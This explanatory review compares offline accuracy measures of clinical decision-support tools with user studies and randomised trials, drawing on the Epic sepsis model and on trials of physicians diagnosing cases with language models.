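# Do clinical decision-support tools help clinicians? User studies and trials compared with offline accuracy

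## What are clinical decision-support tools, and what does it mean for one to help?

A clinical decision-support tool is software that gives health professionals patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations while they are making decisions about care. The category is older and broader than the current wave of artificial intelligence. *The Basics*, an introductory page from the US government's health-technology office, includes reminders, ready-made sets of orders for particular conditions, documentation templates, summaries of a patient's data and aids to diagnosis. Many of these tools follow fixed rules, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. Others use machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from past patients' records instead of following rules written by hand.

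Official definitions often assume that the tools help. The eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS)*, another federal page, defines CDS as technology that "helps care teams make better decisions". Some tools do, but others have had no measured effect, and a few make decisions worse. It is therefore safer to define a tool by what it shows the clinician and to treat whether it helps as an open question.

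### Four kinds of tool

A risk alert estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate and warns staff when the estimate is high. One example is CONCERN, which researchers at Columbia University developed for hospital wards. Nurses who sense that something is wrong tend to check on a patient more often, and at unusual times. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the model uses the frequency and timing of those checks to produce an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see. The score lets doctors who have not been at the bedside see signs of the nurses' concern.

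An image-reading tool marks or classifies a scan, a slide or a tracing. In Germany, radiologists who could choose to consult an AI system when reading mammograms detected more breast cancers without raising more false alarms, according to *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), which summarizes a yearly review of the field by a Stanford and Harvard research network.

Interactive displays of patient records are a form of visual analytics, which combines computation with displays that a user can explore. *Interactive information visualization for exploring and querying electronic health records* (Rind, Wang and colleagues, 2010) compared twelve such systems. Most laid out records along a horizontal timeline, and most handled either a single patient or many patients, but not both. A doctor might use a single-patient display to check whether kidney results began to worsen in the week a new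 drug was started, and a clinic might use a many-patient display to find people with diabetes who have had no recent eye examination.

The newest kind of tool uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read notes and write answers. In Kenya, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI introduced AI Consult, an LLM that reviews visit notes in the background and warns the clinician of possible errors.

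Some of these tools are much easier to test than others. A researcher can compare an image reader's diagnosis with a biopsy result, and a risk score with what happened to the patient, but a timeline makes no diagnosis or prediction to check. *Evaluating visual analytics for health informatics applications*, a 2019 review by Wu, Chen and colleagues, points out that people use such displays to discover things in data, and that discoveries are much harder to count than errors or minutes. A display may therefore have no accuracy score, and the only way to judge it is to watch what people do with it.

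### From output to patient

To affect a patient's outcome, a tool's output has to appear where the clinician is working, and the clinician has to notice it, understand it and act on it. The patient's care then has to change in a way that matters to the outcome. Enrico Coiera, a health-informatics researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, calls this sequence the information value chain. *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory* (Coiera, 2019) describes a chain in which a user interacts with a system, receives information, changes a decision and alters the process of care, and the patient's outcome changes. Each step happens only some of the time, so fewer cases reach each later step.

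Coiera describes a case where researchers had counted the events at every step. Teams providing cardiac rehabilitation received repeated feedback on eighteen indicators of the quality of their care. Of 1,000 indicators in that feedback, 614 (61%) showed a problem. The teams picked 379 of those 614 (62%) for action and followed through on 31 of the 379 (8%), which is about 3% of the original 1,000. The researchers found no change in patients' outcomes.

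If all 1,000 indicators had pointed to a real problem and the teams had behaved as before, they would have completed about 50 actions instead of 31. With the same feedback, raising the rate of follow-through from 8% to 50% would have produced about 190. Coiera therefore attributes the failure to the teams' working conditions and suggests that more resources and leadership might have done what a better tool could not. The teams received periodic feedback on a whole group of patients, so there is no reason to expect the same rates from a ward alert, which gives advice about one patient at the moment of decision. For both kinds of tool, though, the share of prompts that lead to a completed action is found by multiplying the rates at each step.

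The early links are often weak for bedside tools as well. A review by Kouri and colleagues (2022), as summarized on the blog Healthcare Economist, looked for studies that reported uptake, the share of eligible cases in which clinicians open or respond to the tool. Average uptake was 34.2%. Only 12.4% of the otherwise suitable studies reported it, so when a trial finds no benefit, readers usually cannot tell whether the advice was useless or nobody looked at it.

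Advice may have no value even when clinicians read it. Coiera uses decision theory to define the value of a piece of information as the expected benefit of the decision a person makes with it, minus the expected benefit of the decision they would have made without it. If a doctor has already ordered antibiotics for a patient with sepsis, a sepsis alert has a value of zero, however accurate it is. If the alert also interrupts the doctor's other work, its value is negative.

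A tool can still help without improving patients' health. Coiera's example is video calls that replace some visits to the doctor's surgery. If patients travel less and do no worse, the calls have helped. A tool that lets a clinician reach the same decision in half the time could reasonably count as a help too. But its developers need to say beforehand which link in the chain they mean to improve, and someone needs to check that the later links have not got worse.

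Coiera's chain has a much older precedent in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966), which distinguished structure, process and outcome as ways to judge care. Structure is the setting, including buildings, equipment, staff qualifications and how the institution is organised. Process is what clinicians do and whether it matches what medicine currently regards as good care. Outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival. Donabedian described the three as linked in an "unbroken chain" in which each end is the means to a further end.

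A hospital that installs a risk alert has changed its structure. Handler reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools. That figure is also about structure, and Donabedian warned that the link from structure to process or outcome is often not well established.

He called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care but acknowledged that they are hard to use. Many things besides care affect them, some take decades to appear, and they show that something went wrong but not where. People can also disagree about what a good outcome is. He cites fixing a dislocated hip in one position, which counted as good medicine for white patients but could disable Navajo patients, who spent much of their time seated on the floor or in the saddle. Measures of process are less definitive but closer to what the clinician controls. To address the difficulties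 with outcomes, he proposed comparing groups under controlled conditions, which is also the reasoning behind trials of software.

### The person with the tool and the person without it

In 2009 the informatics scholar Charles Friedman proposed that a person working in partnership with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted. He called this the fundamental theorem of biomedical informatics. In *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'*, Maojo and Kulikowski (2013) objected that the statement can't be deduced or demonstrated and is too generic to falsify. They called it an intuitive hypothesis and added that badly introduced computers have often made people's work worse.

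They are right about the general statement, but a study can refute a particular instance, such as "These nurses, on these wards, will catch more deteriorating patients with this alert than without it." The theorem is most useful as a template for the claim that each tool's developers have to show is true. It is false as a law, since Handler describes studies in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice that they could have detected, and made worse decisions than they would have with no AI.

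Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026), in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, nevertheless hold that Friedman's insight "remains true" and extend it to whole health systems. They claim that a health system that learns and "continuously optimizes human-AI collaboration" will outperform humans or AI alone. This is an opinion piece without data, and the wider claim is harder to test than the original because, if a health system failed to outperform, a defender could always reply that it had not yet optimised the collaboration.

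Friedman's comparison differs from the one usually reported in the news, between the machine and the doctor, and the result of one doesn't determine the result of the other. Suppose that among 100 women with breast cancer, a radiologist working alone would find 80 and a program working alone would find 70. If the program's 70 include 10 that the radiologist would have missed, and the radiologist accepts those 10 prompts, together they find 90. If the program instead finds 95 but the radiologist has learned to dismiss its prompts, they still find only 80. The gain depends on how much their errors overlap and on whether the radiologist follows the tool when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. False alarms matter too, because a radiologist who accepts every prompt also accepts the program's mistakes.

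Something like the second case may already be happening with language models. Handler notes that several studies from 2025 found LLMs matching or outperforming physicians on fixed written cases, and that some papers called the performance "superhuman". *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026), a review of tools that clinicians used in practice or in trials, found one eligible trial of an LLM. In that trial of 50 physicians, access to the model did not improve their diagnostic reasoning. These findings do not contradict each other, because the models and cases differed, and the 2025 studies measured how well LLMs performed while the trial measured whether access to one helped physicians.

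### Putting a number on help

To show that clinicians do better with a tool, a researcher needs a comparison group of similar clinicians or patients, studied at the same time without the tool. In most trials this group gets usual care, the care the clinic would have given anyway. Comparing a ward with its own past gives weaker evidence, because staff, patients and treatments change over time.

Randomisation means assigning the tool by chance. It stops the keenest doctors or the best-run hospitals from ending up in the same group, and it balances differences that nobody thought to measure. Some studies instead assign patients by a rule, such as odd and even patient numbers. Reviewers call these studies quasi-randomised, because anyone who knows the rule can predict the next patient's group. Randomisation matters for the evidence on AI tools because four of the nine studies that Taj and colleagues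 reviewed reported fewer deaths, but three of those four were not randomised.

One of the nine, a randomised trial by Yao and colleagues (2021), tested an AI reader of electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, in 22,641 adults at 45 primary-care sites. The software flagged patients whose hearts were probably pumping too little blood with each beat. The trial compared rates of new diagnosis of that condition, which were 2.1% in the group with the tool and 1.6% in the group without.

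The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. Here the odds are 2.1 to 97.9 and 1.6 to 98.4, so the odds ratio is 1.32, where 1 would mean no difference. The difference is 5 more diagnoses per 1,000 patients, which is smaller than "odds 32% higher" may suggest. The odds ratio also exaggerates the increase in the chance of an event when the event is common. Among patients whom the software flagged, diagnoses rose from 14.5% to 19.5%, which is an increase of about 34%, but the odds ratio was 1.43. When a paper leads with odds, it helps to look for the plain percentages.

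A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In the heart trial, the interval for new diagnoses ran from 1.01 to 1.61, so the result is compatible with anything from almost no increase in the odds to an increase of 61%.

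A process measure records what clinicians did, such as whether they made a diagnosis or prescribed the right drug. A patient outcome records what happened to the patient, such as recovery, hospital admission or death. The new heart diagnoses are a process measure, because a diagnosis can lead to treatment but doesn't itself extend life. Outcomes can also be hard to interpret. *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, a page from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports a randomised trial of the nursing-based alert. Patients monitored with the alert had a 35.6% lower risk of death than those under usual care, and a 24.9% higher risk of unplanned transfer to intensive care. Hospitals normally count such transfers as a bad outcome, but as fewer patients died, the more likely explanation is that staff moved deteriorating patients while there was still time to treat them.

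The largest body of trials shows how much effects on the process of care can differ from effects on patient outcomes. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials of on-screen prompts in electronic records, covering about 1.2 million patients, and excluded specialised diagnostic systems such as image readers. The prompts raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In an accompanying editorial, Sarkar praised the choice to report this absolute difference instead of odds. Results varied widely, and the most successful quarter of trials improved care by 10 to 62 points.

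Thirty trials also reported clinical endpoints, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, and the median gain was 0.3 points. Kwan and colleagues used different sets of trials and different methods for the two figures, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of how much of the effect is lost between a changed prescription and a healthier patient. They also caution that the loss will vary with how strongly the recommended care affects health, since a prompt for a treatment with a small benefit cannot produce a large benefit, even if every doctor follows it.

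## What does an offline accuracy score show, and what does it leave out?

Hospitals and developers usually evaluate a clinical tool offline before anyone runs a trial of it. They give the software stored cases, such as old patient records, archived scans or exam questions, and compare its outputs with answers they already have. No clinician uses the tool in care during this evaluation. They report the results as a few standard measures, and working out what a good value would mean on a ward takes some arithmetic.

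### The measures

Suppose a hospital tests an alert for a serious infection on the records of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom had the infection. The alert's sensitivity, the share of infected patients it flags, is 80%, so it flags 16 of the 20. Its specificity, the share of uninfected patients it doesn't flag, is 90%, so it also flags 98 of the other 980. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the infection, is therefore 16 out of 114, or about 14%, which means about six in seven alerts are false.

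An alert's positive predictive value depends as much on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, as on the quality of the tool. If 20% of the patients had the infection, the same alert would flag 160 of 200 infected patients and 80 of 800 others, and its positive predictive value would be 67%. In a test set where half the patients were infected, it would be 89%, but ordinary wards have a smaller share of infected patients, so the value there would be lower.

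Many alerts are based on a score, and the hospital chooses the cut-off above which staff see a warning. A lower cut-off catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, a tool for a rare condition can have an AUROC of 0.9 and still produce mostly false alarms.

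Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. Among patients whose predicted risk is 20%, about 20% should have the condition. A tool can rank patients well but be badly calibrated, because halving every predicted risk would not change the AUROC. Some scores look like percentages but are not. One widely used American sepsis alert gives scores from 0 to 100, but Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

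Net benefit puts a price on false alarms. It starts from the threshold probability *p*, the risk at which a clinician would think it worth acting. Someone who would investigate a patient at a 10% risk is accepting nine needless investigations for each real case, so each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a case found. For *n* patients:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ *n*) − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

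At a threshold of 10%, the infection alert's net benefit is 0.016 − 0.098 × 1/9, or about 0.005, which is equivalent to finding five infected patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Investigating everybody would give −0.089. But for a clinician who would act only at a 20% risk, each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a detected case, and the alert's net benefit falls to −0.0085, which is worse than switching it off.

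Net benefit is the closest of these measures to what a hospital needs to know before buying a tool. But analysts calculate it as if clinicians respond to every flag, and they normally compare the tool with investigating everyone or no one, although clinicians find many of the ill patients without the tool.

### Flagged patients and helped patients

A tool can flag most of the patients who need help and still help few of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that without a tool, clinicians at a hospital would mismanage 50 patients with a certain condition. The tool flags 40 of them. Clinicians have it open for 20 of those 40, act on its advice for 8 of the 20, and change the outcome for 2 of the 8. The tool has helped 4% of the patients who needed help.

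An offline test covers only the step from 50 to 40. Perfecting that step alone would gain little, as with the feedback to the cardiac rehabilitation teams. A version that flagged all 50 would change the result for 2.5 patients on average.

Most offline tests do not measure whether a tool flags the patients whom clinicians would have mismanaged, because they calculate sensitivity over everyone with the condition. Suppose 1,000 patients had the condition and clinicians would have managed 950 of them well without the tool. A tool that flagged 800 of those 950 and none of the other 50 would have a sensitivity of 80% but would help nobody. This problem is easy to overlook because stored records rarely identify the patients whom clinicians would have missed.

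### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of this problem involves sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and is best treated early. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of US patients, sold a model that recalculated each patient's sepsis risk every 15 to 20 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the hospital's cut-off, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Clinicians had not given timely antibiotics in 183 of the 843 cases it caught, so about one in 38 flagged stays involved a patient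 with sepsis whose treatment was late.

Some of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases by billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that this amounted to predicting the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. The researchers used a different definition. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but thought its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

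Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then examined what the model contributed before clinicians acted. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for suspected sepsis) before the patient met the formal definition. Kamran and colleagues calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

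| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With only the earliest scores, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, the same rate a hospital would get by flagging patients at random. The model's inputs probably reflected what clinicians already suspected, as Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suggested in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Researchers call this label leakage. Part of the drop could also occur because a record holds fewer results early in a stay, and a doctor who orders a lactate test does not necessarily suspect sepsis. Whatever the reason, the earliest scores would give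 little help to a clinician who has not yet begun to worry about a patient.

Epic disputed the implications of this result. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a company spokesperson said that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings, with different workflows, and had published evidence of better patient outcomes. This is a vendor's account, but the point is fair, since how well a model ranks patients does not prove whether its alerts prompt useful care.

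### What has happened to the model since

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic says that by August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still running the original.

The new version is much more accurate than the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. They also ran a version of Kamran's test, counting only scores from before the clinicians' first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model caught,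 its warning came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of recognizing sepsis, depending on the health system.

Those AUROCs cover only patients the model could score. Its predictions are unreliable in the first hour of a visit if no blood count has come back, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This excluded between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases at the four systems. They then set the cut-off at each system so that the alert caught 60% of the remaining cases. At Michigan, where 30% of cases were excluded, that is about 42% of all sepsis cases. Staff may well have spotted many of the excluded patients without the alert, since they were so ill on arrival.

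Results also varied from place to place. The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied a different hospital's cut-off could get far more alerts or catch far fewer cases than expected. Positive predictive value at those cut-offs ranged from 13% to 26%.

The accuracy score also depends on the mix of patients in the test. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of version 2 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston, hiding its scores from staff, and found an AUROC of 0.89 over 198,494 visits. But in 68% of those visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Much of the overall figure therefore came from separating seriously ill people from people well enough to leave, which doctors can usually do without help.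 The result also varied with the definition of sepsis, as the same scores gave AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under the three definitions in common official or research use.

A model that updates every 15 minutes can be evaluated by patient or by prediction. The usual method is by patient, using each patient's highest score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied both methods to 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area. Evaluated by patient, version 2 of the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they also silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the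 AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later, correct ones.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-by-patient method overstates a model's accuracy. For patients who develop sepsis, it takes the highest score from the hours just before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Most patients without sepsis go home within hours, so the model has little time to make errors on them. The hospitals in their study used the general version of the model without local retraining, which may be why Wong and colleagues found higher figures, 0.75 to 0.85, when they also counted by prediction. Neither method is simply correct, but counting each hourly prediction is closer to a nurse's experience of receiving alerts one at a time.

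Finally, once staff can see the alerts, their responses can distort the accuracy score. If a warning leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the records will show a false alarm, and the tool will look worse than it is. The tool can also look better than it is, because the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used requires orders for a culture and for antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to place both orders can therefore help the patient meet the definition, which makes the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not change after the switch and all four systems had already been using the older alerts. They collected no evidence on whether the new version saves lives.

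### Time saved on paper

Offline studies sometimes report benefits in clinical-sounding units such as minutes. In *Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department*, Van Der Haas, Roskamp and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts whether an emergency patient will need a hospital bed. On stored records from a Dutch hospital, doctors had taken a median of 131 minutes to order an admission, and the model reached the same answer in 20. The study's main result is the 111-minute difference.

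No doctor used the model, so nobody saved those minutes. To save them, a doctor would have to admit a patient after 20 minutes based on the model's prediction, and a bed would have to be free. Nearly a third of the model's predicted admissions were wrong, and the figure counts only the correct ones. The inputs with the most influence were the doctors' own orders for tests of inflammation, kidney function, blood count and blood cultures. As with the first sepsis model, some of the apparent ability to predict probably came from people who were already working on the problem. Van Der Haas and colleagues call for studies in real care.

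How early a sepsis alert comes depends on when sepsis is taken to begin. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read written versions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the research definition, so an alert that comes two hours before that point could still be late. The 7-hour figure probably overstates how early clinicians act on a busy ward, since they may act sooner when they know they are reading a test case.

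### Exam questions

For language models, the stored cases are often exam questions. Handler cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. Exam scores are easy to compare across models, but small changes to the questions can lower them. Handler also describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers changed the correct option in multiple-choice questions to "none of the other answers". The medical content stayed the same, but the accuracy of leading models fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third.

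The models may have partly learned to recognise familiar answers. But the change also altered the task somewhat, because a test-taker now has to reject every listed answer instead of spotting a good one. Either way, the original score overstated how well the models would cope with a patient whose diagnosis was not on the list.

In 2024 Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested models from the Llama 2 family on the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain. Some had matched ChatGPT on medical licensing exams. Given all the information at once, the three general-purpose models correctly diagnosed 59% to 68% of cases. When they had to ask for examinations and tests themselves, accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%. Doctors who read 80 of the cases averaged around 90%.

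Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The gap between performance on exams and on clinical records has persisted, however. BRIDGE, a 2026 benchmark, covers 95 language models and 87 tasks built from real clinical data. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, a paper on interpreting descriptions of seizures, summarises BRIDGE as finding that even the strongest commercial models remain unreliable on everyday clinical documents.

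### What happens when physicians do the judging

A stronger design uses real questions from doctors and has other doctors judge the answers. The largest recent example is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). It used 620 questions that US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a language-model service built for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered them. Then 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty, without knowing which system wrote each one.

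The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence came out ahead on all five qualities the physicians rated, with margins of 25 points for accuracy, 30 for clinical usefulness and 39 for source quality. For accuracy, Claude and Gemini were close to zero and GPT-5.5 was at −21. Ties were common. Against GPT-5.5, the physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15% and about equal in the rest. When the researchers counted only verdicts of "much better" or "much worse", the accuracy margin shrank to 10 points.

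OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the participating physicians. The researchers had no ties to the company, fixed their analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% finished the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence's answers, by 23 points for accuracy, and OpenEvidence won by 14 points on questions from HealthBench, a public test set that OpenAI released in 2025. These checks make it unlikely that favouritism explains the whole result.

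The physicians did not agree very closely. Feng and colleagues measured agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 100% is perfect, and got between 23% and 38% for four of the qualities and 9% for how easy an answer was to verify. They call most of these values moderate to high, but the usual interpretation would rate them lower. An average over more than a thousand such noisy verdicts can still be informative, but no single verdict deserves much weight.

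Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, reporting that general-purpose models beat specialised clinical ones. One journal reviewer thought the first submission had "fundamental flaws" in its design and claims, according to the peer-review file for *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The published study took its real-world questions from an organisation's ChatGPT service and had 12 physicians at a single institution rate the answers, according to Feng and colleagues. In each study, the type of tool that did better was the one whose users had supplied the questions. People may ask different things of different tools, and makers tune each tool to what its users ask. The HealthBench result is evidence against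 this being the full explanation, and nobody can settle the matter while the ChatGPT questions remain private.

Even a perfect version of this study could not show that any of the four systems helps. The physicians rated answers to another doctor's question, typically in about two minutes, with no patient in front of them. They chose the better of two answers, so both could have been wrong, and the margins don't show how often the answers contained dangerous errors. The study also didn't record what the doctor who asked would have done without an answer, or what they did with it. Simon Spichak, who covered the dispute for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, noted that there is little real-world data on whether either kind of model improves patients' outcomes, although more than 80% of physicians use AI tools in their practice.

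### What offline testing is good for

Offline tests are cheap and repeatable. The Michigan teams needed only scores that the hospital's computers had already calculated and records the hospital already held. Wong and colleagues ran both versions of the sepsis model on the same patients and found the newer one better at every site and every cut-off. Making that comparison any other way would take an expensive trial.

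Having language models grade the answers could make the tests even cheaper. Feng and colleagues tried this with the three general-purpose models in their study. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but they ranked the others differently and gave more extreme margins, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. For now, a hospital would need to check a model's grading against that of human experts before relying on it.

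Offline tests are also good at screening out bad tools. If a model ranks patients no better than chance before clinicians have acted, as the first Epic model did at Michigan, there is little reason to give it to staff. A high score is weaker evidence that a tool will help. It justifies testing the tool with clinicians, first on written cases and later in a working clinic, where tools with good scores have failed for reasons that don't appear in stored records.

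Testing on stored cases has its clearest advantage over a trial when the danger is rare. If a tool gives harmful advice for a type of patient who makes up 1 in 10,000, a trial in which 5,000 patients receive the tool has about a 60% chance of including none of them. Offline, a researcher can collect or write 200 such cases, change one detail at a time, such as a pregnancy or a drug allergy, and check whether the advice changes when it should. The same cases can be used to test every new version without exposing a patient to a wrong answer.

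## What do experiments on written cases and stored images show?

In a simulated-case experiment, clinicians work through written cases or stored images with and without a tool, and researchers compare their answers. The cases often resemble those in offline tests, but the researchers are testing the clinician's decision. The answers don't affect patients' care, so researchers can try a tool early and even give clinicians wrong advice on purpose.

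### How the experiments work

The best-known example is the trial of 50 physicians that Taj and colleagues reviewed, in which access to a language model did not improve diagnostic reasoning. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) recruited trainees and fully qualified physicians through three American medical centres. They randomly assigned 25 to use GPT-4 alongside their normal reference sources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and the other 25 to use only the reference sources. Everyone had an hour to complete up to six cases.

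The cases described real patients and came from an unpublished collection of 105, so they could not have been in the model's training data. The researchers replaced phrases that would reveal a diagnosis. For each case, a physician listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two graders scored the whole answer against a points scheme without knowing which group the physician was in. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases three times and mixed its answers in with the physicians' before grading.

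A tool helps if clinicians score higher with it than without it. The gap between their score with the tool and the tool's score alone shows how much of the tool's ability reaches their final answers.

Doctors vary a great deal, so a trial with different doctors in each group needs many of them. In a crossover design, each clinician works both with and without the tool, in random order, so researchers can compare the same person's results in both conditions. A radiologist who has seen a scan with the tool's mark on it may remember the mark when reading the scan again without the tool. To reduce this risk, researchers can leave a gap between the two readings, called a washout, or use different cases for each condition.

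In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on the same day, first alone and then with a language model. Any improvement could have come from the model or from seeing the cases a second time. A control group that diagnosed the cases twice without the model would have shown how much came from the second look.

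Other studies collect clinicians' opinions of a tool without scoring their decisions. In *CHORAL*, Koh, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 22 psychiatry clinicians to compare two systems that interpret patients' sleep, movement and phone data between visits. The clinicians preferred the more elaborate system for how it weighed evidence and gave them grounds to challenge its conclusions. On stored data, that system was no better overall at predicting patients' conditions than assuming that nothing would change (balanced accuracy of 0.673 against 0.672), although it caught 40% of the deteriorations that this assumption misses. The ratings do not show whether the clinicians would have made better predictions with it.

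### Early trials with GPT-4

In the diagnostic trial, the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, based on only three runs through the cases. Its estimated lead over physicians without GPT-4 was 16 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

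*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a second trial published in 2025, had a more favourable result. In it, 92 physicians worked through five cases on patient management. As before, half had GPT-4 and half had only conventional resources. A panel of experts had agreed on the scoring in advance. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case, according to a 2026 review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

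The review suggests that the two trials' results may have differed because of the tasks, the scoring or how physicians used the model. The true benefit may also have been the same in both trials, since a benefit of 3 to 8 points would fit both intervals.

### Newer models and harder cases

The largest gain came from a trial on rare diseases. Tools can help most with cases that clinicians know little about, and rare diseases are an extreme example because most doctors seldom or never see them. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomised 84 physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals to internet search alone or to search plus RaDaR, a model the team had trained on rare-disease cases. Among the 76 who finished, physicians with RaDaR diagnosed 49.4% of cases correctly and those with search alone 28.0%, in about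 the same time. Without any help, the two groups had scored 13% and 12%.

Despite the gain, doctors in the RaDaR group had high or very high confidence in 66% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27% in the search group. A confident wrong diagnosis could be more dangerous than a hesitant one, because the doctor has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used cases closer to everyday practice, drawn from messages in which primary-care doctors at Stanford had asked specialists for advice. In a crossover trial, 101 American generalists each wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The researchers scored the plans against lists of actions that specialists had rated, giving more weight to errors that could cause severe harm. Physicians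 scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below the leading models working alone.

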